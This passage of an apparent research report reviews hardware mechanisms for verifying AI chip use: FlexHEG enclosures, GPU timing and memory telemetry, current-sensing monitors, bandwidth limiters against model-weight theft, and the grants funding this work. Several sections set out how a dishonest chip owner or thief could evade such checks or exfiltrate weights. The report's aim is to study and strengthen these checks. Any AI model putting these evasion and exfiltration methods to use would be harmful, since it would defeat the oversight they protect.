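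The 2025 roadmap also set a lower initial requirement for the enclosure than SFF's call, which asked for a device that disabled itself when someone tampered with it. The roadmap began with a tamper-evident version for existing data centres, perhaps using seals and cameras, because engineers could make one sooner. Tamper evidence would not stop a state that had decided to break a treaty openly.

### Could a state break in?

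In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, although the cost per device was hard to estimate. The workshop paper by O'Gara and colleagues lists protection against state attackers as an open challenge.

In its call, SFF replied, much as Ansari later did, that the enclosure only had to make each attack expensive and likely to fail, because training a leading model took tens of thousands of chips. Making each attack expensive doesn't help much against a firmware flaw, because a state that found one might be able to use it on all its chips at once. Petrie and Aarne accept this and consider a case in which a state assigns thousands of experts to look for such flaws.

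Dalrymple is more optimistic about software. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple argued that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, citing DARPA's 2013–2017 HACMS project as evidence. If so, a small guarantee processor is a sensible place to try writing such software. But a mathematical proof about the software would not protect the chip against a laser attack or a badly written rule.

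A state might also help design the device and plant a weakness in it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that is secretly vulnerable to a particular laser attack. The defences they propose include publishing the design, taking random chips apart to check that they match it, and using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision. Voting would protect against one dishonest manufacturer but not against a hidden flaw in the enclosure around all three, and they acknowledge that defending against such flaws may be very difficult.

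Early versions would probably rely on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in existing chips. Daniel Genkin's research at Georgia Tech found major vulnerabilities in TEEs, according to the university's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Petrie and Aarne had already warned that TEEs were probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They proposed using TEEs as a temporary measure, backed by inspections, intelligence work and additional sensors.

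### What a chip cannot judge

Some rules are hard to check no matter how secure the chip is. A guarantee processor can count operations, but it can't determine whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system wants to repair or exploit them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues add that developers may be unable to define many safety properties of advanced AI precisely enough for a chip to test them.

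This was a serious problem for Dalrymple's original vision, in which chips would enforce the rules without reporting their location or activity to any authority. In its call, SFF had said that FlexHEG would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Eight months after the interim report, the four authors judged key parts of that vision technically and politically infeasible, at least for early versions. They now expected occasional inspections to be necessary, and inspectors would need a registry of the chips' owners and locations.

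They also doubted that early devices could limit what future updates did. To ban a future rule that made chips report to the authorities, for example, designers would have to define such reporting precisely and build the ban into firmware that nobody could change. Any mistake in that firmware would be permanent.

In response, the definition of FlexHEG was broadened to include devices that only verify claims, without enforcing anything. An owner could choose to make these claims, or a government could require them. This is easier to build and gives regulators less direct power over owners, but it leaves enforcement to governments. It also makes FlexHEG more like the other verification schemes described earlier, with the benefit that one processor could support many kinds of claim.

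Time is the other practical difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG in large data centres by 2027. They estimated that new chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development. Adding it to existing equipment might take only two to four years, if integration was easy. Petrie and colleagues argue that the research is worth funding even if the full system arrives too late, because better enclosures would also protect AI models from theft, and a few trusted machines would be enough for states to test one another's models. Both uses require hardware that can withstand a capable attacker, so funders would learn more from a published attempt to break a prototype than from another demonstration that it works.

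## GPU usage measurement at Worcester Polytechnic and UMass Amherst

The clearest candidate for a hardware experiment funded by SFF's FlexHEG round comes from its joint grant to Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In February 2026, Saleh Monfared, Fatemeh Ganji and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic and Daniel Holcomb of UMass Amherst released the preprint *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They wanted to know whether an outsider can tell that a GPU is busy without trusting the GPU or its host, the computer that controls it.

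### Whether the grant paid for the work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the $233,000 recommendation without specifying a project, and the preprint doesn't acknowledge any funder, so the link between the grant and the preprint is an inference.

The circumstantial evidence for it is fairly good. The authors come from the same two universities, and the preprint appeared about 14 months after SFF planned to finish awarding the grants. The preprint also cites the August 2024 FlexHEG memo. Holcomb and Patrick Schaumont, who developed a tamper sensor with Tajik, had both attended the workshop with hardware-security academics that month.

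The missing acknowledgement is only weak evidence against the link. The first page still has placeholder text where a conference's name would go, so this was probably a submission draft, and authors often add acknowledgements after acceptance. But researchers can spend general support on many things, and Tajik's work on detecting tampering is closer to what SFF asked for. The grant probably supported at least part of the GPU study, but only the researchers or the funders could confirm it.

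No peer-reviewed venue appears to have accepted the paper by December 2026, so it counts as a measurement in a preprint on this report's scale.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power use, and that a regulator might adapt them. Monfared and colleagues object that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress such counters. Trusted execution environments could protect the readings, but researchers have repeatedly broken them.

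The alternative is to give the chip some work and time the answer. Suppose State A from the earlier treaty example says one of its chips is idle. State B sends the chip a hard calculation and knows how long an idle chip of that type needs to finish it. If A is secretly running a language model on the chip, the two jobs compete and the answer comes late. A correct and prompt answer is evidence that the chip had capacity to spare.

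Monfared and colleagues describe four situations. In the hardest, B can trust neither the host nor the GPU. In the other three, the host has a TEE, both machines use Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, or the host is secure but the GPU is not. They focus on the hardest case but claim only to provide rough indicators of use, not full resistance to attack.

B also can't tell from a late answer what else the chip is doing, such as whether A is running a permitted chatbot or a banned model. The method therefore suits a rule that chips must stay idle or keep some capacity free much better than a rule about what A may train.

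### Hash puzzles

The simplest test works like Bitcoin mining. B sends a fresh random number, and the GPU searches for a second number that makes a hash of the two fall below a target. The GPU has to find the number by trial and error, but B can check a solution with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues use a hash function called Argon2id, which needs a lot of memory, so the search occupies the GPU's memory as well as its processors.

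Luck plays a large part in how long this takes. A GPU that has searched for a minute is no closer to a solution than when it started, so the solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. B therefore has to add up the times for many puzzles. If B sends *n* puzzles, the longest total time it should accept is:

limit = χ² ÷ (2λ) + *n* × *t*₀

Here λ is the number of puzzles per second that B requires the chip to solve, and *t*₀ is the network delay for each puzzle. To keep false accusations to 5%, B sets χ² to the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom.

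If a chip with no hidden workload needs five seconds per puzzle on average, λ is 0.2 and 20 puzzles should take 100 seconds. The percentile for 20 puzzles is 55.8, which gives a limit of 55.8 ÷ 0.4, or about 139 seconds before network delays. If a hidden language model makes each puzzle take a third longer, the expected total is 133 seconds, still under the limit, and the chip would pass about three times in five. With 100 puzzles, the limit falls to 117% of the expected time, and B would detect the same slowdown almost nine times in ten. The preprint suggests using about 20 puzzles or more, but 20 would be too few for a slowdown of this size.

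### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function removes most of the luck. The GPU squares a starting number, divides the result by a fixed number N and keeps the remainder. It then repeats these steps with each new remainder. Each round depends on the previous result, so the rounds can't run in parallel on additional processors.

For example, if N is 77 and the starting number is 4, the first three results are 16, 25 and 9. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use the factors to calculate a much later result without doing all the squarings in between. Real versions therefore use an N so large that finding its factors is impractical, and whoever creates N must keep the factors from A. The GPU also returns a short proof, so B doesn't have to repeat all the squarings.

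Monfared and colleagues ran 256 of these chains at once on an Nvidia T4, an older and much smaller data-centre GPU than the H100. Chains of about a million squarings took 5.216 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Doubling the length raised the average to 10.278 seconds. Timing one chain is more informative than timing 100 hash puzzles, whose average time would still be uncertain by about 10%.

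### Matrix puzzles

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and recent GPUs have special circuits for it called tensor cores. Delay functions run on the GPU's general-purpose circuits, so they might miss some of the activity of a model that mainly uses tensor cores. The matrix puzzle is meant to detect this activity. The GPU multiplies pairs of pseudorandom matrices until the hash of a product falls below a target.

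B can check a matrix product with little computation by using Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the GPU reports that X × Y = Z. B picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, multiplies it by Y and then by X, and compares the result with Z × *r*. If Z is wrong, each round of this check has at least a 50% chance of exposing the error. The experiments used five rounds, so a wrong product had at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Rounding can make a correct product fail, so the check has to tolerate small differences or use whole-number arithmetic.

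This saves the regulator a lot of calculation but little communication, because the regulator still needs the whole matrix product. The H100 experiments used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, so one product takes up more than 2 gigabytes even at two bytes per entry.

The reported times are also hard to reconcile with the description of the puzzle. Multiplying two matrices of this size takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, or at least 0.07 seconds on an H100. At difficulty level 8, the GPU should need 256 products on average, which would take about 18 seconds, but the measured average was 0.238 seconds. Perhaps each attempt used only a small part of a product. At difficulty level 10, the average without a language model was 1.321 seconds in one experiment and 2.258 seconds in another. A regulator would have to understand these differences before setting a time limit.

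### Running a language model alongside

Monfared and colleagues then ran the puzzles on GPUs that were also running language models. The percentages below show how much longer the puzzles took than on a GPU with no model running.

| Language model | Memory used by the model | Delay function on a T4 | Matrix puzzle on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.134 s | 2.258 s |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2 GB | 6.865 s (+34%) | 2.995 s (+33%) |
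| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 9.250 s (+80%) | 3.802 s (+68%) |
| Llama-2 | 12 GB | 6.041 s (+18%) | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 GB | Not reported | 4.685 s (+107%) |

Hash puzzles on the T4 also slowed down, and the 9 GB model again had a larger effect than the 2 GB one. These differences are large, and they are easy to see because the delay function's times vary little. But a regulator could not use the delay to estimate a model's size. Llama-2 used the most memory on the T4 but slowed the delay function least, probably because it relied more on tensor cores.

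A dishonest owner can simply pause the language model when a puzzle arrives. If B sends a five-second puzzle once a minute, A can answer at full speed and run the model for the other 55 seconds. B can prevent this by sending puzzles almost continuously, but then the puzzles use most of the chip's capacity. The experiments kept the models running, so they don't show how well the puzzles work against an owner who pauses the model.

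The times in the table are also GPU running times recorded on the machine itself. In the treaty case, A controls that machine and could report false times, so B would have to use its own clock and accept the extra network noise.

### Checking that data stays in memory

The fourth test avoids most of the continuous work by occupying the GPU's memory, so that there is less room for a hidden model. On an H100, it works like this:

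1. B fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data.
2. After a random wait of up to 120 seconds, B sends some fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU combines these numbers with the stored data in an Argon2id calculation that reads memory in an unpredictable order.
4. The GPU returns one short hash. B checks that the hash is correct and that it arrived on time.

If A has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the host. The data also has to be truly random, because if B sent a short formula for generating it, A could delete the data and recreate it when the challenge arrived. Using random data means delivering much more, 600 terabytes for 10,000 GPUs.

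The preprint estimates the extra delay by dividing the size of the data by the speed of the link, but does not give the speed. An H100's PCIe connection can carry 128 gigabytes a second counting both directions, or 64 in the relevant direction, so the estimated delay for 60 gigabytes is about 0.94 seconds. In the experiment, the time difference between data in the GPU's memory and data in the host's memory was more than 350 milliseconds.

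The two figures agree only in that 940 milliseconds is more than 350. If the typical gap was close to 350 milliseconds, it was little more than a third of the estimate. Moving all 60 gigabytes in that time would require 171 gigabytes a second, which is faster than the connection's rated speed for both directions combined. Links usually run below their rated speed, so allowing for that would make the disagreement larger.

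One possible explanation is that the GPU fetches some data while it is still hashing the rest. Suppose hashing takes 600 milliseconds when all the data is in the GPU's memory. If fetching and hashing overlap completely, the slow case takes about 940 milliseconds, so the gap is 340 milliseconds. The calculation might also read only part of the data. At 64 gigabytes a second, a 350-millisecond gap corresponds to about 22 gigabytes. The formula ignores the time needed to read the GPU's own memory, but that is only about 20 milliseconds for 60 gigabytes.

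A gap of 350 milliseconds would still be easy to detect on most networks. But the experiment compared storing all the data in the GPU's memory with storing it all in the host's memory, and A might move only 10 of the 60 gigabytes. For 10 gigabytes, the formula gives a delay of about 156 milliseconds, while scaling down the measured gap gives about 58 milliseconds. A could also store the data in a neighbouring GPU. The links between H100s carry about 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, which would reduce the predicted delay for all 60 gigabytes to 133 milliseconds.

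A could also exploit network delay. B has to subtract the normal travel time of a message, so A could add 400 milliseconds to every reply while B is measuring that time. Later, A could move the data out of the GPU and remove the artificial delay, and the reply would still seem to arrive on time. B could prevent this by putting its own timing device next to the GPU, but it would then need access to A's data centre.

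### Choosing when to check

The random wait stops A from using the memory between checks and restoring the data just in time. Monfared and colleagues choose each wait uniformly between 0 and 120 seconds, for an average of 60. Suppose A moves the data out immediately after each check and restores it ten seconds later. The next check has a 10 in 120 chance, or about 8%, of arriving while the data is gone. Over 30 checks, which take about half an hour, B has a 93% chance of catching A at least once.

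Monfared and colleagues considered exponentially distributed waits and found no practical advantage in them, but such waits would help against this cheat. An exponential schedule with the same 60-second average would give B about a 15% chance of catching each attempt. A check would be equally likely at every moment, whereas under the uniform schedule A knows that a check is least likely just after the last one.

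### Letting another machine answer

A might send the puzzle to a different machine and leave the declared GPU free for other work. To discourage this, the preprint proposes tasks that GPUs do much faster than ordinary processors. It also proposes a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic. The memory test would mix this fingerprint into the stored data.

This fingerprint identifies the GPU's model but should be the same for any two H100s, and Monfared and colleagues accept that one H100 could take the place of another. This may not matter much for the memory test, because an H100 with the usual 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only one 60-gigabyte block. If A has a spare, undeclared H100, A gains nothing by using it for the test, because A could run the hidden model on it instead.

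Timed puzzles are more vulnerable. If each declared chip receives a five-second puzzle once a minute, one spare chip could answer for up to 12 of them in turn. To prevent this, B could send all the puzzles at the same time, or use a fingerprint that distinguishes individual chips, such as the one Tee and Happel tested.

### Power, memory and speed

Monfared and colleagues compared the tests' overhead by running language models for ten minutes alongside each one. The three kinds of continuous puzzle noticeably increased the GPU's average power draw and left less memory for the model. The hash puzzles and delay functions also noticeably slowed the model's text generation. If a regulator kept 10,000 H100s running puzzles at their full 700 watts to show that they were doing nothing else, the chips would draw 7 megawatts.

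The memory test added almost no power draw and barely slowed the model, because it ran only when a challenge arrived. But a 60-gigabyte block leaves about 20 gigabytes free on a typical H100, enough for the 9-gigabyte Qwen model but not the 48-gigabyte version. That limit is useful if the purpose is to exclude large models, but unacceptable for an owner with permission to run one. Frequent timing checks could also reveal something about a legitimate customer's workload. Random delays would protect the customer but make cheating harder to detect.

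### What remains unmeasured

In the preprint, Monfared and colleagues do not report how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one. The formula for hash puzzles can limit false accusations once a regulator has chosen the required solving rate, but they leave formal thresholds for particular chips to future work. They also say the tests do not provide cryptographic proof of correct execution. The verifier can check the answer to a puzzle but can only make a statistical guess about everything else the GPU did.

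For comparison, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report 98.2% accuracy for their classifier and tested it against 20 families of evasion strategies. Monfared and colleagues asked a different question, so their method could not have produced a directly comparable figure. Still, a regulator would need error rates before acting on a late answer, ideally from tests in which a second team tried to hide a model. The published tests also used language models answering prompts, so they do not show how training would affect the times.

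### How it compares with FlexHEG

Monfared and colleagues measure the chip from outside without modifying it, so their method could work on GPUs that owners already have. None of their four tests is a component of the FlexHEG design in SFF's call, and they use no guarantee processor, interlock, secure enclosure or tamper response.

The method also provides much less information than a guarantee processor would. A timing test covers only the period in which the chip is working on the puzzle, and a memory test covers only the data B put there. Neither could certify that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* sets the standard that no credible effort should be able to break the rules, and the GPU tests fall far short of it.

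They could still be useful before FlexHEG devices exist, or as a check on chips whose built-in reports a regulator doubts. SFF had also invited applicants to challenge the assumptions behind FlexHEG, and a study of what outsiders can learn without trusted hardware arguably does that. But it does not test the enclosure, which was one of the least certain parts of the design.

The team is well qualified to work on that problem. *Chypnosis* (2025), a paper on side-channel attacks that lower a chip's voltage, cites several earlier hardware papers by team members. Monfared and Tajik co-wrote one on detecting tampering and malicious circuits from a device's electrical impedance, and another on extracting secret data in a similar way. Ganji and Tajik worked on attacks that use the light a chip emits. The GPU study needed little of this expertise because it did not require opening a chip or attaching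 a probe.

No other AI governance paper by the four was easy to find by December 2026. In May 2026, Tajik gave a talk on tamper detection at the AViD workshop, which suggests some of the team's work is moving closer to the enclosure problem. A published test of impedance sensing on a data-centre GPU at full power would address that problem much more directly, because the sensor would have to distinguish a probe from the ordinary effects of heat and changing workloads.

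## Longview Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals

In 2025 another funder, Longview Philanthropy, offered between $2 million and $10 million for technical research on verifying how people use AI chips. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited many kinds of work, including research like the Worcester Polytechnic and UMass Amherst team's measurements of GPUs from outside. Longview advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

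The call was open until 6 June 2025. Applicants first wrote at most 300 words about who they were and what they might work on. Longview thought this should take less than an hour. Applicants didn't need a finished plan, because Longview would help strong candidates develop one and could pair them with collaborators. It aimed to respond to initial applications within a month and to decide on full applications within three months.

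These terms suited a hardware-security professor who knew nobody in AI governance. Longview also accepted applicants from any country or type of organisation, whereas SFF had limited companies and individuals to four countries.

### The five areas

| Area | What Longview wanted |
|---|---|
| Designs and prototypes | Location checks accurate to about 100–500 kilometres, offline licensing on current Nvidia GPUs, bandwidth limiters and analog sensors |
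| Retrofittable enclosures | Tamper protection for existing Nvidia GPUs, around a chip, a board, a tray or a rack, that works with air and liquid cooling |
| Adversarial testing | Attempts to break secure boot, key storage and trusted execution environments (TEEs) on chips such as the H100, and to break the new prototypes |
| A focused FlexHEG organisation | A founding team that could produce working FlexHEG devices within two to three years |
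| Workshops and conferences | Meetings that bring together hardware security, cryptography, machine learning and government |

The FlexHEG organisation might have received $2 million to $10 million to get started, the same range as for the whole call. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a full FlexHEG programme starts at $10 million, so the organisation would have needed more money later.

Longview's offer to fund adversarial testing was an advance on the earlier efforts. The CNAS report had suggested a prize for finding flaws, and Reuel and colleagues had asked how secure TEEs on AI chips were, but neither could fund the work. Longview was prepared to pay for dedicated attack teams, closed competitions for vetted experts, or open competitions, and was particularly interested in flaws that a manufacturer could fix only in the next generation of chips.

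Longview mainly wanted to deter covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it. It thought inspectors could check ordinary companies without special hardware, and that a state indifferent to being caught would probably defeat any mechanism. A successful design therefore only had to make tampering less attractive than the alternatives, perhaps with help from cameras and inspections. This standard is much easier to meet than the FlexHEG memo's, which required a mechanism that no credible attack could defeat.

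### Slowing the theft of a model

An AI model's weights are valuable, and a thief can copy them like any other file. Longview put their size at hundreds of gigabytes, whereas the text a model sends to its users takes up very little space. A bandwidth limiter exploits this difference. It counts the data passing through a server's outgoing connection and holds back anything above a set rate.

Suppose the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so a thief could copy them in 40 seconds. If a limiter allows only 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The server could still send its users about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, assuming four bytes per token. The limiter doesn't need to recognise stolen data, so encrypting the weights or disguising them as chatbot answers wouldn't help a thief.

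A 58-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time, and a thief can shorten it. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the delay to about two weeks but make the model somewhat worse. Popular models also commonly run on many servers. If 100 servers each have their own limiter, a thief who controls all of them can send a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in about 14 hours.

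Moving the limiter to the edge of the building doesn't solve this if its allowance must cover the legitimate output of all 100 servers. The owner would need to set the allowance closer to what users need, or check that outgoing text came from the model. Naci Cankaya's method for reproducing a model's output exactly could help with that check.

The limiter must also be the only way data can leave. An attacker could otherwise leak data by varying a server's power draw in a pattern that can be read from outside. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a data centre could hold such leaks to around kilobits per second for each rack or pod without prohibitive component costs. At one kilobit per second, leaking 500 gigabytes from one rack would take about 127 years, but 1,000 racks each leaking a different part would take about 46 days.

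Someone who controls a server's software could turn off a limit that runs in it. Longview Philanthropy therefore wanted tamper-resistant limiters that work with existing AI equipment, and competitions in which some teams build limiters and others try to get around them. When Longview wrote the call, US export controls required such limits for model weights in certain locations, so there was some demand for a product.

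RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter design. The design divides the data centre into sections connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and uses small, purpose-built components that engineers can verify mathematically. It also requires fixed software and limited connectivity, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. A bandwidth limiter offers less protection but would interfere much less with a commercial service.

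Placed between groups of chips, a trusted limiter could also enforce the limits on cluster size that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

### Sensing what a chip is doing

Analog sensors measure physical signals such as power draw, electromagnetic emissions and heat. Longview wanted inspectors to use these side channels to estimate how many clock cycles a chip had run or to distinguish training from inference. The sensors could be new devices or existing parts, such as network cards modified to keep a secure log of their activity.

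Training and inference both include a forward pass, in which data moves through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and an update, which applies those changes. A sensor can check the chip's current for signs of these extra phases without recording the training data or the weights.

The sensor may not need to be very fast. Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a coil around an H200's power cables, found that most of the useful signal from AI work lay below about 20 kilohertz. Keeping only one in 256 of their readings, or about 39,000 a second, barely affected their classifier. A slower sensor should make the equipment cheaper, and it may also protect customers' privacy because it collects less information about their work.

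The parts are affordable for a small group. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Robi Rahman's project page on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, lists equipment costing about $13,000. Most of that is for computers with six gaming GPUs. The sensors, their supporting electronics and a 3D printer come to about $1,900, including $150 for a coil like Gargiulo and Kulp's. Manifund approved the proposal, but the approval doesn't show how much money Rahman raised.

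Rahman proposed the project because an owner could forge the software readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Their classifier also detected only 42.6% of training that hid small updates among inference. Gargiulo and Kulp also had the most trouble with this kind of disguise.

### Learning only from permitted work

Both of those classifiers learned from examples of training, including disguised training, so a new disguise might get past them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the inspector records the chip's current while it does that work. Later, a current that differs too much from that recording sets off an alarm.

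Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. A program learned the patterns of idle time and inference, then scored how unusual each five-second window of current was. Kimpson used a second recording of permitted work to set a threshold that 5% of its windows exceeded. To reduce false alarms, the monitor reacted only when three of five successive windows were above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training inside permitted inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if 10,000 GPUs each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

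The recordings of permitted work are the weak point, because the inspector makes them on the operator's chips. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of ordinary training to the 340 windows in the second recording, so that training made up just over 5% of the total. The training windows scored highest, which raised the threshold into the range of their scores. The monitor then missed every window of one run in which hidden training shared the GPU with inference, although it had previously caught them all. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have had no warning.

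An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the first recording left out idle time but the second included it, idle time looked unusual and raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. An inspector could find this mistake by running known training, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. The same check would not reveal the operator's 90 seconds of training, because in that case the monitor still caught more than 99% of undisguised training.

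This result is useful because inspectors can use it to decide which part of the process to guard. But Kimpson tested only a small model, with 168 million parameters, on a single GPU, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the monitor. Like Gargiulo and Kulp's study, Kimpson's is a measurement reported in a preprint.

### How the criteria suited universities

University researchers need publications, and students need them to start a career. Longview helped by strongly preferring open results and requiring applicants to explain how they would share their findings, code and hardware designs. But it did not require refereed papers, so a group could have met the openness criterion by posting its files online.

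Longview also required proposals to apply to current hardware, specifically leading Nvidia GPUs. Reviewers would probably be more interested in an attack on an H100 than in one on a simulated chip, and another laboratory could buy the same GPU to check the result. But proposals also had to account for cost, heat and speed in clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Showing that a mechanism works at that scale is mostly production engineering and requires equipment that few if any universities own.

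Longview Philanthropy prioritized mechanisms deployable within one to five years, preferably through firmware updates or retrofits. This made sense given how quickly AI was advancing, but many hardware researchers publish new circuits, which manufacturers could add only to future chips. Petrie's design for thousands of small off-switches, for example, would have fit the timetable poorly.

Every applicant also needed a concrete plan for getting industry to adopt the work. A university could offer a proof of concept, answer a specific technical question or develop protocols for using the mechanisms, any of which might lead to a paper. An applicant could instead build something ready for use and sell it to chipmakers, though a professor who did so might have spent more time on customers than on experiments. That option favoured companies, and Longview was willing to give them grants without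 taking equity.

Adversarial testing was probably the best match for academics, because security conferences regularly publish attacks. A serious flaw in the H100's secure boot would make a good paper even if no government adopted a hardware mechanism. A failed attack is harder to publish, but Longview also wanted evidence that would convince people, including those without technical training, that mechanisms were secure.

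### Dependence on Nvidia

Most of these projects required Nvidia's chips, but the call didn't mention any help from Nvidia. The company signs its GPU firmware and keeps the source code private, so a university can't load a modified version onto an H100 to test a licence or an operation counter. Researchers could imitate the mechanism on another chip or run it on the host computer, but the owner might then be able to bypass it.

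The location prototype that existed when Longview wrote the call had this problem because it trusted the server's main processor. Longview suggested signing the replies in Nvidia's hardware or creating an encrypted channel between the GPU and the distant landmark servers. The first option would need Nvidia's cooperation, and the second might be difficult without access to the firmware.

Studying Nvidia's existing security features is also slow. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, researchers had to reconstruct how the system works because it is proprietary and very complex. A group hoping to attack the system might spend a large part of a grant on that reconstruction.

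Nvidia opposes kill switches, which offline licensing resembles, but has been more accommodating about location verification. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the company acknowledged that it could feasibly develop a system to transmit limited data about a chip's location and configuration. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the necessary firmware update would probably not take Nvidia much work.

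Nvidia is developing its own location software, so outside researchers may contribute more by attacking that software than by building an alternative. They have more freedom with enclosures and clamp-on sensors, which they can test without changing the firmware. Enclosure designers would still benefit from Nvidia's data on heat and packaging.

### Who received money

Longview's page for the call does not list grantees. The one grant with an easily found public record went to Selçuk Köse and Zeljko Ignjatovic, who are on the electrical and computer engineering faculty at the University of Rochester. According to the university's *New Funding* (2026), they received $500,000 from Longview for a project called "On-chip Voltage Regulators as Analog Sensors for AI Workload Verification".

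The announcement doesn't mention the 2025 call, but the project's title is very close to the call's heading "Analog Sensors for Workload Verification", which suggests a connection. The timing is less clear evidence, because the university published the announcement on 29 June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Longview had hoped to decide within about four months, not counting the time applicants needed to write a full proposal. But contracts can take a long time, and universities don't always announce grants immediately.

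A voltage regulator keeps a circuit's voltage steady as the circuit's demand for current changes, so its adjustments carry information about what the circuit is doing. A sensor based on these adjustments would be much harder for an owner to remove than a coil around a cable. It might also show which part of a chip was active, whereas the coil measures only the total current through the cables.

An outside group can't add a regulator to an H100, so if the project needs a new regulator design, Nvidia or another manufacturer would have to build it into a future chip. If the regulators in current chips are good enough, the researchers would still need a way to get readings from them that the chip's owner couldn't forge. The university's short notice does not specify which approach the researchers chose.

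No paper or prototype from the project was easy to find by December 2026, only five months after the announcement. Unlike the earlier think-tank reports and agendas, the grant shows that Longview's money reached university hardware engineers. In size, it was about equal to the University of Southern California's recommended grant in the SFF round and larger than either of the other two university grants.

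The recent experiments with analog sensors are weak evidence for the request's influence. Gargiulo and Kulp credited Pivotal Research and Amodo, not Longview. Kimpson, of the University of Melbourne and MATS, also used an H200 hosted by Amodo. Both studies closely match Longview's request, but neither has a clear public link to Longview funding. Longview also runs private funds that report only to donors, so it may have made grants that outsiders can't see. It is unclear whether Longview ever funded the proposed FlexHEG organisation.

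### Other calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, ran a much broader call on AI governance. Its *Request for Proposals* covered six subjects, including law, international governance and technical AI governance. The examples of technical AI governance included compute governance and security for model weights, but not enclosures or sensors. First-time grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so one large grant could equal the minimum Longview planned to spend on its entire call.

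Coefficient Giving's general call suited academics better in some ways. Coefficient expected many good research proposals to identify an audience, possibly including a publication venue, and preferred researchers at established institutions such as academic laboratories. But a specialist in tamper protection would have had to work out how that expertise applied to AI governance, which Longview's call explained in detail. Coefficient closed its call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. That may work well for researchers it already knows, but newcomers lost an open way to apply.

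FAR.AI's quick grants after the May 2026 AViD workshop were closer to Longview's subject than the Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, which covers security technologies for AI more generally, including provably secure architectures and computing infrastructure. Foresight says it is changing the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

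The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, also invited academics to propose hardware-related research, on subjects such as scaling up confidential computing and testing the security of its components. In July 2026, it announced unrestricted grants of $45,500 each for two of the 35 proposals (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026). One went to David Oswald and Qifan Wang of Durham University to study information leaks when language models run on confidential GPUs.

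That much competition for fairly small grants suggests that academics will apply for hardware-security money when the topic is close to their existing research. The Durham project's stated subject is the security of AI services, but it could help regulators judge how far to trust a GPU's TEE.

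## Hardware-security papers from outside these efforts

Hardware specialists have also studied AI chips without any clear prompting from the governance calls and workshops. They wanted to protect companies' models, keep cloud customers' data private or, in one case, improve export rules. Their papers give some idea of what researchers would have done without the recruitment efforts.

The examples below come from searches by title. Nobody reviewed the full 2024–2026 programmes of the security conferences USENIX Security, IEEE Security and Privacy and CCS, the hardware-security venues CHES and HOST, or the architecture conferences ISCA and MICRO, so the examples can't show how common such research is or how often papers at those venues cite governance proposals. The funding for some of the work is also unclear, so the main reason for treating it as independent is the authors' stated motives.

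### Locking a model to approved chips

A company that installs an AI model on a customer's device risks having the customer copy the weights. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) looked for low-overhead ways to make the copy useless on other hardware. The eight authors were at Imperial College London, Cambridge and Google DeepMind. The paper counts as peer-reviewed hardware work, although it appeared at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which specialises in the security of machine learning rather than chips.

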